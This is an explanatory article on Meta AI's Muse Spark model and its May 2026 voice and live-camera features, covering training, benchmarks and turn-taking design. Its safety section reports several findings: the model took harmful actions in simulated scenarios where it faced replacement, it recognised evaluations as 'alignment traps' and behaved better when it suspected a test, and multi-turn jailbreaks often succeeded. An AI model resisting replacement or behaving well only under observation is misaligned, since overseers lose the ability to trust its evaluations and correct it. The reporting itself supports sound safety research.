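# Meta AI's Muse Spark voice conversations and live camera assistance, launched in May 2026

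## What Meta announced on 12 May 2026

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, offers an AI assistant called Meta AI. People can use it in its own app, on meta.ai, in the social apps, and through the smart glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Since 8 April 2026 the assistant has run on Muse Spark, a model that Meta built. On 12 May 2026 Meta announced that Muse Spark would also power spoken conversations in the Meta AI app, and that Live AI, which lets the assistant answer questions about what a camera shows, would come to the phone. Live AI had previously been available only on the glasses. The company also expanded the assistant's shopping mode, gave dates for bringing the model to its glasses, and described two experiments in its social apps.

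Meta published all this in a few hundred words added to the top of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the post in which it had launched the model a month earlier. Meta described some features as already available, others as ones it was "bringing" or "starting" to bring, and two as features it was only testing.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta Superintelligence Labs makes Muse Spark. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up the division on 30 June 2025, reportedly after growing unhappy with Meta's Llama 4 model, released that April. He put Alexandr Wang in charge as chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and Meta had just agreed to invest $14.3 billion in it for a 49% stake. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, took over the product side. Meta's older research groups moved under the new division. Meta once also used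 the name "Meta AI" for its research arm, so older articles about "Meta AI" may not be about the assistant.

Muse Spark was the first model from this reorganisation, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push into AI. It runs only on Meta's computers, unlike Meta's earlier Llama models. Those were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own machines. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, noted that at launch people could try it on meta.ai with a Facebook or Instagram login, while Meta gave selected users a private preview of the programming interface.

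Meta wrote in April that it hoped to open-source later versions. In August 2026 it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, but that is a smaller model meant for personal computers, not the one behind the assistant. Outsiders can test the assistant's voice and camera features, but they cannot inspect the model or run it under conditions of their own choosing, so they rely heavily on what Meta publishes. Fortune (2026) recalled accusations in April 2025 that Meta had manipulated test results for an earlier model, which a Meta AI executive of the time denied.

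Muse Spark is the model that powers the Meta AI assistant. Muse is a separate app that Meta launched in September 2026, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. Meta released version 1.1 of Muse Spark in July 2026.

### Four terms

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which token, or piece of text, is likely to come next. A short common word is usually a single token, while a long or rare word takes several. To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to everything that came before, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

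A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, pictures and speech. Typically, software first converts the picture or sound into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens inside the model, so the model can work on a photograph and a typed question together. This lets someone photograph a shelf of snacks and ask which has the most protein, one of Meta's examples from April.

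Meta promised "faster voice responses" in May but gave no latency in seconds for either the old version or the new one. Latency in a spoken exchange is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. During that time, the system has to decide that the speaker has finished, produce the first tokens of an answer, turn them into sound, and send data over the network in both directions. The model produces its answer token by token, so speech can begin before the answer is complete, and a longer answer need not add much to the wait.

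### The promises, feature by feature

The update began with the voice feature, which Meta calls Voice Conversations. A user can interrupt the assistant, change the subject or switch languages mid-conversation. As they talk, the assistant can generate images and show maps or recommendations from Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook. Meta described all of these as current features of the app.

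Meta was vaguer about Live AI, saying that it was bringing the feature to the app but giving no date. Users would be able to point their phone at a landmark, or at something around the house that needed attention, and ask about it. Meta AI could already answer questions about a photograph, but in a Live AI session it receives images and sound continuously, so the user does not have to take a picture for each question.

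Shopping mode, the part of Meta AI that finds and compares products, had been available since the April launch. In May Meta added local listings from Facebook Marketplace alongside results from the rest of the internet, with a map to locate each item. Users could narrow the results by price, style or distance. They could also type @ and a brand or creator's name to browse that account's public content, and scroll through products in a new grid.

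Meta gave both places and dates only for the glasses. It planned to bring Muse Spark to the Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada gradually over the following few weeks. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens, would get it in the summer. Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* (2026) reported that Meta repeated this timetable the same day in reply to a user's question.

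Muse Spark was starting to power Meta AI in search bars, group chats and posts in the social apps. Again, Meta did not name any countries or give a completion date.

| Feature | Device or app | Country | Promised date | Status on 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Conversations | Phone, Meta AI app | None named | None from Meta; that week, according to Android Central | Rolling out |
| Live AI | Phone, Meta AI app | None named | None | Announced |
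| Marketplace results in shopping mode | Meta AI | None named | Immediate | Available |
| Muse Spark on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta | Glasses | US and Canada | Over the following few weeks | Starting to roll out |
| Muse Spark on Meta Ray-Ban Display | Glasses | None named separately | Summer 2026 | Announced |
| Muse Spark in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads | Social apps | None named | None | Starting to roll out |
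| Side chats | Group chats | None named | None | Testing |
| @meta.ai mentions | Threads | Five countries, none of them the US | None | Testing |

The table does not show where the phone features launched. Meta applied the "US and Canada" limit only to the glasses, so that limit can't be assumed to cover the phone. The evidence for the phone is indirect. In April Meta wrote that the new assistant features were starting in the United States and would reach more countries in the coming weeks, and in May Android Central, an American site, reported that the app update was arriving that week. The United States was therefore very probably among the first countries to get Voice Conversations. India received the feature in the same week, and Meta AI opened in South Korea. There is no official list of countries for 12 May, and even the American date for Live AI on the phone is uncertain, because "bringing"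 could mean that day or some months later.

### Side chats

When a member of a WhatsApp group calls on Meta AI by typing its name, everyone in the group sees the question and the answer. Side chats are meant to avoid this awkwardness by letting one member tap the Meta AI icon and get an answer, based on the group's discussion, that the others do not see. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* listed WhatsApp among the apps where Meta was testing side chats.

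On WhatsApp, at least, the public test seems to have started later than the May update suggests. That month, Meta introduced Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with the assistant, and promised Side Chat for WhatsApp "in the coming months", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*. On 19 May, The Star's *Incognito chats with AI are coming to WhatsApp* (2026) also described Side Chat as still to come. The first users appear to have got it in June. WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's test versions, reported that month in *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* that a very small number of people on Android and iPhone had received it, and that WhatsApp had set no date for a stable release. WhatsApp appears not to have announced one since.

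In the version WABetaInfo described, the user opens a separate dark panel by swiping left in a conversation or choosing "Ask privately". There the user can type a question or choose from a list of suggestions. The assistant can summarise recent messages, explain something in the chat or help draft a reply without the user having to copy and paste anything. It can also search the web, which is on by default but can be switched off.

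In the May update, Meta used "private" for an answer that other members of the group do not see. On WhatsApp, the word also means that Meta cannot read the exchange. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so normally only the devices of the people in the chat can decrypt them. An assistant running on a server would break that arrangement, so Meta substitutes Private Processing, an isolated environment on its servers that handles the request without exposing the messages to Meta or WhatsApp and stores nothing afterwards. According to WABetaInfo, the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits audited the system and confirmed that it meets strong standards. Meta did not mention Private Processing in the 12 May update, so side chats in its other apps may not have the same protection.

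WhatsApp also blocks Side Chat in conversations where disappearing messages are on or where someone has turned on Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that stops AI features from accessing a chat's messages. According to WABetaInfo, both limits exist to respect users' choices, and the processing would be secure with or without them.

### Mentions of @meta.ai in Threads

Threads is Meta's network for short public posts, a competitor to X. X users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Meta's test copied the idea by letting users write @meta.ai in a post or reply to get a public answer from the assistant. The test began in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore. Engadget wondered whether users might manipulate the Threads version into embarrassing answers. X had attributed some of Grok's more prominent failures to such manipulation.

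The complaint that took hold was that nobody could block the @meta.ai account, which was visible everywhere, including in countries outside the test. Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* found that "Users cannot block Meta AI" topped the platform's trends on the day of the announcement, with more than a million posts by Threads' own count. Some users reported the account for spam because doing so normally leads to an offer to block, but the block did not take effect. When Engadget's reporter tried this, the offer never appeared. Users could still mute the account, mark its posts as "not interested", or hide its replies under their own posts.

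A million posts on a trending topic show that the complaint spread widely, but not what share of Threads users objected, and many of the people posting could not have used the feature. Still, Meta knew from experience that people might object. It had earlier launched AI-generated profiles on Instagram that people could not block, called the problem a bug, and closed the project.

This time Meta kept the public test running and also offered the assistant in private messages. *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* (Fielding, 2026) reported that Meta opened the assistant in Threads' direct messages to all users worldwide on 27 July. Users can send the assistant a post, image, link or video and ask about it without anyone else on Threads seeing the answer. Meta said this was for people who wanted context from the assistant but did not want to hold the conversation in public. The public mentions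 announced in May remained a test in the same five countries, with the account replying in the language of the original post, according to TuttoAndroid's *Meta AI sbarca nei DM di Threads* (2026). Two and a half months after the protest, users still could not block the account.

### The app's place in the App Store

Muse Spark brought people to the Meta AI app. Within a day of the April launch, the app climbed from 57th to fifth place in Apple's App Store, according to Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores. On 12 May, Hall's article *Meta AI app enhanced with new features using Muse Spark*, on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, listed it as fourth by downloads among free iPhone apps in the United States.

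That ranking reflects how many people installed the app relative to other apps, not how many use the voice feature. Someone who installs the assistant may only type to it, or may open it once. Hall took the ranking on the day of the announcement, so the downloads behind it came almost entirely from people who had not yet heard of the new voice mode. The ranking also leaves out Android phones, every country other than the United States, and everyone who uses Meta AI through WhatsApp or Instagram without installing the separate app. Meta wrote in May that the new assistant was reaching "billions of people" across its apps, but that describes how many people can access it, and the company gave no number for those who talk to it.

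## Muse Spark, the model behind the features

The answers people hear from Meta AI come from Muse Spark. Meta published a good deal about the model around its launch, including a technical post, a description of its benchmark tests and a safety report of more than 150 pages. These documents cover what the model can do and how training improved it, but contain very little about its size or construction.

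### Inputs, outputs and what Meta withheld

*Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists text, images and speech as the model's inputs, up to 262,000 tokens at a time, and text as its only output. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, that limit is nearly 200,000 words, far more than anyone will say in one conversation. Sound and images also use tokens, so a camera session would reach the limit faster than talk alone.

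The article lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and maximum answer length as undisclosed. The parameter count, or number of weights, is the usual measure of a model's size. Accounts of the model's inputs differ slightly. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) includes video among them, which may only mean that the model can take in a series of still frames.

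If Muse Spark could output only text, the app probably used a separate text-to-speech model to produce speech. This is an inference from the model's listed inputs and outputs, since Meta did not explain in May how the app did this. Meta could also have built a version of Muse Spark that generates sound directly and kept the name. But it later described dedicated speech models, Muse Voice Transcribe and Muse Realtime Voice, which makes a separate component more plausible.

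### How Meta trained it

Training had two main stages. In pretraining, the model learned general patterns from a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, it attempted problems, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers.

Meta claimed that its new pretraining methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. Its researchers trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law to the results, which is a curve relating a model's error to the computation used to train it. Scaling laws often take the form E = E₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where E is the error, C is the computation, and E₀, a and b are constants estimated from the small models. The researchers could then calculate how much computation the new methods needed to reach a given level of performance and compare that with the older model's.

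Llama 4 was a weak model to compare against, though, since critics had widely panned it, according to Fortune. The claim is also about training efficiency, so it does not show that the finished model answers faster, although more efficient training may have helped Meta get good results from a small model.

Meta claimed that the gains from reinforcement learning are predictable and carry over to new tasks. It tracked pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of solving it at least once in 16. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 by making the model repeat one favoured approach, but pass@16 then stops rising because the 16 attempts are nearly identical. Meta reported that both measures grew with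 the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added a similar amount. Accuracy also rose on tasks the model had not seen in training.

How far such gains carry over seems to depend on the underlying model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the October announcement of a larger model, compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, a later version of Muse Spark. Both did better on unfamiliar tasks with more computation for reasoning. But Muse Wonder Full did better on those tasks than Muse Spark's trend would predict from Muse Wonder Full's scores on familiar ones. Meta attributed this to later training generalising better when it starts from a stronger base. This matters for a public assistant because people will ask it things its developers never thought of.

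The third claim concerned thinking time. Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which means that it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are made of tokens, so they take time and cost money. During reinforcement learning, Meta rewarded correct answers but subtracted a penalty for long reasoning. In simplified form, the reward is R = A − λT, where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the length of the reasoning, and λ sets the price of each token. (This is the general idea, not Meta's own formula.)

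On some tests, including the American mathematics competition AIME, the model at first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further.

Some outside evidence supports this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a set of ten benchmarks called the Intelligence Index. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark used about 59 million tokens to complete it, compared with 116 million for GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

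### Why a small, fast model suits conversation

Meta described the April model as "small and fast by design". A smaller model is usually faster and cheaper to run because the computer processes fewer parameters to produce each token. Low running costs matter for a free service that reaches as many people as Meta's apps do.

Short reasoning helps even more, because the model does all of its reasoning before it speaks the first word. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would keep the user waiting ten seconds, and 100 tokens only one. Ten seconds of silence on a voice call sounds like a lost connection, whereas people typing a question can look at something else on the screen while they wait.

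Meta AI can also divide a question among subagents, which are runs of the model working at the same time. In Meta's example of planning a family trip to Florida, one subagent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for things to do with children. If each part took four seconds, a single agent would need twelve seconds, while three subagents would need about four, plus the time to combine the results. Subagents use more computing power at once, and the answer isn't ready until the slowest one finishes.

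For harder problems, Meta built Contemplating mode, in which several agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Meta found that this gave better answers with about the same latency as a single agent thinking for longer, which is still slow for a conversation. Meta did not say in May whether the voice feature uses subagents, or whether it runs in Instant mode, the assistant's quick default, or Thinking mode, which reasons before answering. Instant seems more likely because Meta promoted the feature's speed.

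### The April scores

Muse Spark scored close to the best models of April 2026 on most tests but did not lead overall. The scores below come from Meta and Artificial Analysis, as collected by *Life After Llama*, the developer site Lushbinary and LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*. A dash means these collections give no comparable figure.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
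|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Mix of ten benchmarks | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Reading charts | 86.4 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| MMMU Pro | Problems with pictures, many subjects | 80.5 | – | 82.4 | 77.3 |
| ZeroBench | Very hard visual questions | 33.0 | 41.0 | 29.0 | – |
| HealthBench Hard | Health questions | 42.8 | 40.1 | 20.6 | – |
| DeepSearchQA | Research on the web | 74.8 | – | 69.7 | 73.7 |
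| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 77.4 | – | – | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Computer tasks using typed commands | 59.0 | – | – | 65.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 42.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 68.8 |

Muse Spark's worst result was on ARC-AGI-2, where a model sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing and has to work out the rule. It scored 42.5% with two attempts at each puzzle, more than 30 points behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini. It was also behind in programming. Meta had acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model does on its own.

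Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says the company generally gave each rival the better of its own published score and Meta's attempt to reproduce it. That rule is fair, but it did not settle the comparison on DeepSearchQA, where Muse Spark led in tests in which Meta gave every model the same search engine. LLM Stats lists 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on that test, probably from a run with tools better suited to Claude. Meta warned that rivals might do better in a set-up made for them.

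No test on Meta's list measures speech recognition, response time or how well the model handles interruptions. The picture tests are more useful for judging the camera features. Two of them come fairly close to what people might ask a phone. SimpleVQA has 2,024 factual questions about images, and ERQA has 400 questions about where things are and how they fit together in physical space. Both use still images, so neither tests what happens when the camera moves or the user changes the question halfway through. Muse Spark had its clearest lead on charts, which are a small part of what people point cameras at.

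Meta also tested every model at its highest reasoning effort. Voice users probably get a faster, less careful version, so these scores are closer to an upper limit on voice performance than a forecast of it.

Tests of invented answers may be more relevant to everyday use, since a listener has no text to check. SimpleQA Verified scores models on short factual questions, giving credit both for answering correctly and for not guessing wrongly. Muse Spark scored 70.8, well above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 78.0. Another test uses questions about a chart that the model hasn't been given. Muse Spark made up an answer about a third of the time, though this was the lowest rate of the four models.

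### Why the scores for Humanity's Last Exam differ

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. Meta's technical post gives Muse Spark 58%, while Lushbinary's table gives it 50.2%. Both scores are for Contemplating mode, so a difference in mode cannot explain the gap.

The higher score probably comes from runs with tools, and the 50.2% from runs without them. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists Muse Spark at 58.4%, which matches Meta's rounded figure. In the runs with tools, Meta let the model use a web browser and type commands into a computer, but blocked sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, presumably because copies of the questions circulate there. GPT-5.4 Pro also scores higher on Zoom's leaderboard (58.7%) than in Lushbinary's table (43.9%), which fits this explanation.

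Artificial Analysis measured a third figure, 39.9%, in ordinary Thinking mode, compared with 44.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.6% for GPT-5.4. Of the three Muse Spark figures, this one is the best guide to normal use of the assistant, because a team of agents working on one exam question has little in common with a spoken reply.

### What the safety tests found

Meta's rules for releasing models, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Meta may release a model only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control within that limit. It rated chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards were added, because Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would substantially help someone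 carry out an attack.

The safeguards included refusing dangerous requests and monitoring for persistent misuse. On BioTIER, one of the refusal tests, Meta AI refused 98.0% of requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison favours Meta because Meta tested its own finished product with all its protections, but tested the rivals through their programming interfaces, which leave out any extra protections in the rivals' apps.

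The model did less well against persistent attackers. When another AI model adapted its prompts over several turns, 44.6% of the attacks on Muse Spark succeeded. The rate was 31.7% for Claude, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini. Muse Spark also took harmful actions in 47.7% of simulated office scenarios where it faced replacement or a conflict over its goals, while GPT-5.4 and Claude took none. Meta considered this result not yet relevant, because Meta AI did not work as an independent agent.

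Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, evaluated a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch. The model often recognised that a scenario was a test, and Apollo found the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" it had observed in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark called scenarios "alignment traps", named organisations such as Apollo, and concluded that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with ordinary users.

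Meta then had another language model read Muse Spark's reasoning and mark any sign of suspicion. The average rate was 17.6% on publicly available tests and 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had not discussed publicly. Muse Spark may have learned about the public tests from its training data, or the internal ones may have looked more realistic. The method misses any suspicion that Muse Spark did not write down, so the true rates could be higher.

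Meta then checked whether the model behaved differently when it was suspicious, and reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. That figure may understate the effect, because the 20 include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness. Meta compared suspicious and unsuspicious runs in only 10 of the 20.

In all three cases, Muse Spark did better when it suspected a test. It was better at declining questions it could not answer, and slightly better at following the right instructions when several conflicted. In the test with the missing chart, it invented an answer in 14% of the runs where it suspected a test and 32% of the others. The 32% figure is more realistic for someone whose camera has failed to send a clear picture. Meta cautioned that suspicion may not have caused these differences. For example, an obvious trick question might be easier both to recognise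 as a test and to answer well.

Meta decided that the finding was no reason to hold back the release. It had found almost no sign that the model knew it was being tested for dangerous capabilities, and no effect on the results behind the launch decision. This is a reasonable argument about weapons and cyberattacks, but a weaker one about the scores for honesty and invented answers, which come from the kind of test the model recognised most often.

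Meta published no results for live speech or live video. It wrote that its content safety tests covered many languages and different "input and output modalities", so they may have included speech, but it gave no figures for any of them. When Meta introduced its safety reports, it promised to show evaluation results and explain where its testing fell short. It also promised to publish further reports if it released the model in substantially different settings. It later did so for Contemplating mode, but appears not to have for Voice Conversations or Live AI.

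### Later versions, and the model in use in December 2026

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes it as a model for agentic tasks, which are jobs it carries out in several steps with tools, and reports gains in coding and in understanding images. The model could take in one million tokens, almost four times as many as the April model, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse Spark 1.1 AI Model* (2026). Meta now calls the April model Muse Spark 1.0.

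*Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that version 1.1 ranked sixth on Text Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The model scored 1,490, only 15 points behind Claude Fable 5. This result is the closest of the later ones to ordinary use of an assistant, even though Text Arena has no spoken answers.

Version 1.2 followed on 5 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it fifth on a test of office work, such as preparing presentations and analysis, and gave it a score of 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Muse Spark had been weak on Terminal-Bench in April, but its April score came from an earlier edition of the test, so the two scores can't be used to calculate exactly how much it improved.

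Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, again focused on coding and long tasks. The model also became better at working out which task a new message refers to, even when the user interrupts. This could help in conversation, but Meta described it for agents working through a list of jobs and did not test it with speech. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that the price had not changed.

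Meta released the weights of a Muse Spark model on 15 October, giving outsiders their first close look at one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active. The model uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, which makes it much faster than its total size suggests. The file name of the announcement's preview image suggests that the model is version 1.2. The April model may have a similar design, but the release does not prove it.

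Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a copy of the open model repackaged for personal computers, is labeled as taking images and text as input and producing text. The label does not list speech as an input or output, so running the open model at home would not reproduce Meta's voice feature.

Meta's newest models went to other products. In October, Meta offered Muse Wonder to developers and promised it to subscribers of Muse, the personal agent app. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember for repetitive agent work, such as extracting information from long documents. Muse Spark 1.3 had also started in Meta's coding product and programming interface. In the launch details for Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, Meta did not list the Meta AI assistant among the products that would get either model.

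As of December 2026, Muse Spark is still the model behind Meta AI as far as Meta's announcements show, but the version is uncertain. Meta warned in its safety report that it might update the assistant's system frequently, so users may well now have something newer than the model it tested in April.

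## Voice Conversations in the Meta AI app

Users start a voice conversation by tapping a button in the Meta AI app before typing anything. They can end it by saying "Hang up" or "I'm done", according to a Meta help page. When Meta (2025) launched the app in April 2025, people could already talk to the assistant while doing other things on their phones, and an icon showed when the microphone was in use. They could also turn voice on by default with a setting called Ready to talk.

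With the abilities Meta listed in May 2026, someone planning a day in Lisbon might ask for a good viewpoint, interrupt to ask about the weather, switch to Portuguese and get a map or a generated image on the screen. The April 2025 app could already generate and edit images during a voice conversation. The clearest changes in May 2026 were the new model and Meta's promise of fast responses.

There appears to be no published hands-on test of the May feature. Hall and Android Central both covered it by quoting Meta's post, and Tom's Guide's *I tried Muse Spark* describes the assistant as it was in April. The closest available test is a review of Meta's 2024 voice mode, Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with Meta AI Voice*. The reviewer could interrupt the assistant every time and found it more responsive than smarter rivals that processed sound directly. But it would recite only snippets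 of real poems and stories, and its own stories were a paragraph or two long. The review is too old to be strong evidence about Muse Spark, but it shows that interruption worked in Meta AI well before May 2026.

### Two ways to build a spoken assistant

The older design is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Developers can improve or replace each program separately, and they can use the same language model to answer typed questions.

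A chain loses information because everything has to pass through text. A transcript of "Fine." does not show whether the speaker was pleased or annoyed. The recogniser's mistakes also carry over to the language model. If the recogniser is transcribing English and the user switches to Spanish, it may write down similar-sounding English words, and the language model then answers a question the user did not ask. Handling code-switching, or changing language between or within sentences, therefore depends first on the recogniser and then on the language model.

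A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound, with no separate recogniser or synthesiser. It can use tone of voice, and it avoids the delays of handing work from one program to the next. However, *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj et al., 2025) notes that such models often fall behind text models on complex reasoning.

Some speech-to-speech models are also full duplex, meaning that they can listen and speak at the same time, as people on a telephone can. A half-duplex system works more like a walkie-talkie, with one side active at a time. Moshi, a public model that Shih and colleagues used in their experiments, shows how full duplex works. It divides sound into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 per second, and represents each frame with eight numbers. It keeps three streams side by side: the user's sound, its own sound and the text of its own speech. At each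 frame it estimates

P(aₜ₊₁, wₜ₊₁ | a₁…ₜ, w₁…ₜ, u₁…ₜ)

where a is the model's own sound, w is its own text, u is the user's sound and t is the current frame. In words, the model predicts its next sliver of speech from everything that both sides have uttered so far. Silence is one of the possible predictions, so the model makes a fresh choice between talking and keeping quiet every 80 milliseconds.

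That freedom also causes problems. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) points out that one badly placed token, such as a word spoken while the user is still talking, can produce a sequence unlike any in the training data, which the model then has to continue. Full-duplex models have also needed a lot of training speech. According to the same paper, SyncLLM, which Meta helped to build, used 212,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, or about 24 years of continuous talk.

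In a mixed design, a language model can take in sound directly and write its answer as text, which a synthesiser then reads aloud. Companies can also offer more than one design. ChatGPT has real-time voice modes and a Standard mode that transcribes the user's speech before answering, though OpenAI will retire Standard on 11 December 2026.

### What happens when the user interrupts

Suppose the assistant is partway through a list of five restaurants when the user says, "Wait, only the ones open now." Engineers call this barge-in. A chain would typically handle it as follows:

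1. The microphone picks up the user's voice mixed with the assistant's voice from the loudspeaker, and software subtracts the assistant's.
2. A voice activity detector registers that someone is speaking. The app stops the audio and cancels the rest of the answer.
3. The app cuts its record of the conversation back to the words it had actually played.
4. The recogniser transcribes the new request while another piece of software judges when the user has finished.
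5. The language model writes a new answer from the shortened record and the new request, and the synthesiser starts to speak.

A full-duplex model has no such sequence. The user's voice is already part of its input, so after a few frames of "Wait, only", the most likely continuation is silence, and the model stops talking. Once the user finishes the request, speech becomes the most likely continuation again.

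The assistant shouldn't stop speaking for many of the sounds it hears, though. Listeners say "uh-huh" to show that they are following, which linguists call a backchannel, and an assistant that stopped at any voice would fall silent each time. In *DuplexAct* (2026), a test of full-duplex models, the model should carry on through an ordinary "uh-huh", a remark to someone else in the room or other people's talk in the background. If the user asks for more detail, it should elaborate, and if the user corrects a fact, it should revise what it says next. After some backchannels, it should shorten or simplify the rest of its answer. A chain can make these distinctions too, but it needs extra software to classify the sound, and while that software runs, the assistant either talks over the user or pauses for no reason.

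A voice model can also make mistakes because its record of the conversation runs ahead of what the user has heard. It may write the text of a 20-second answer in two seconds. If the answer lists five restaurants and the user interrupts after the second with "Book that one", the text already contains all five. In *What Did I Just Say?*, Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026) fed a full-duplex model's speech back to the model as the audio played. Models trained this way did better than other full-duplex models on their test, which checks whether the reply fits the last item the model finished saying before the interruption.

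*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) measures how a model handles interruptions, using a benchmark that times how long it takes to stop speaking (stop latency) and to begin its next response (response latency). The benchmark also counts how often the model addresses what the user said and how often it just resumes its old answer.

### Where the delay comes from

Even when nobody interrupts, a chain has to detect when the user has finished speaking, which is called endpointing. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but people also pause mid-sentence. If the limit is 500 milliseconds and someone says "Book a table for…" and then pauses for 700, the assistant cuts in too early. Raising the limit to 800 milliseconds prevents that interruption but delays every other reply by 300 milliseconds. Better endpointing also uses the words and intonation, since "Book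 a table for" is plainly unfinished.

The numbers below are invented to show how the stages add up. They are not measurements of Meta AI.

| Stage | Simple chain | Well-tuned chain | Full-duplex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 600 ms | 250 ms | No separate stage |
| Finishing the transcript | 100 ms | 50 ms | No separate stage |
| First words of the answer | 350 ms | 200 ms | 160 ms |
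| First sound | 150 ms | 100 ms | 40 ms |
| Network, both directions | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,300 ms | 700 ms | 300 ms |

Endpointing takes up nearly half of the wait in the simple chain. A language model that produced its first words twice as fast would save 175 milliseconds, or about 13% of the total. Muse Spark's speed could therefore account for some of the "faster voice responses" Meta promised, but a large improvement would probably have required changes elsewhere in the system too. The full-duplex column is a best case, because a model without an endpointing stage can still misjudge a pause and start speaking too soon.

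People answer each other much faster than either chain responds. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoided both overlap and silence. The study timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversations. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese to 469 for Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Later research on 24 languages found an average of 59 milliseconds, according to *Human turn-taking development*.

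The simple chain in the table takes about six times as long as the 208-millisecond average, and the well-tuned one takes more than three times as long. The comparison is a little unfair to the chains, because a yes-or-no question needs less thought than many of the questions people ask an assistant. Still, even the Danish average is shorter than the well-tuned chain's delay.

People can't compose a sentence in 200 milliseconds either. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, finding and encoding a word takes 600 milliseconds or more, and composing a sentence from scratch takes well over a second. Speakers reply quickly by starting to prepare their response while the other person is still talking.

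Shih and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to get Moshi to do the same. They first trained it to reason in text before answering, which made it 2.4 times as accurate on average across a set of spoken reasoning tasks, but also slower. The next problem was when to begin. For "What is the capital of France?" the model needs the last word. For "What is the capital of France is it New York or Paris?" it could begin several words early. They defined a measure of how complete a question is after its first p words:

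ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X₀)

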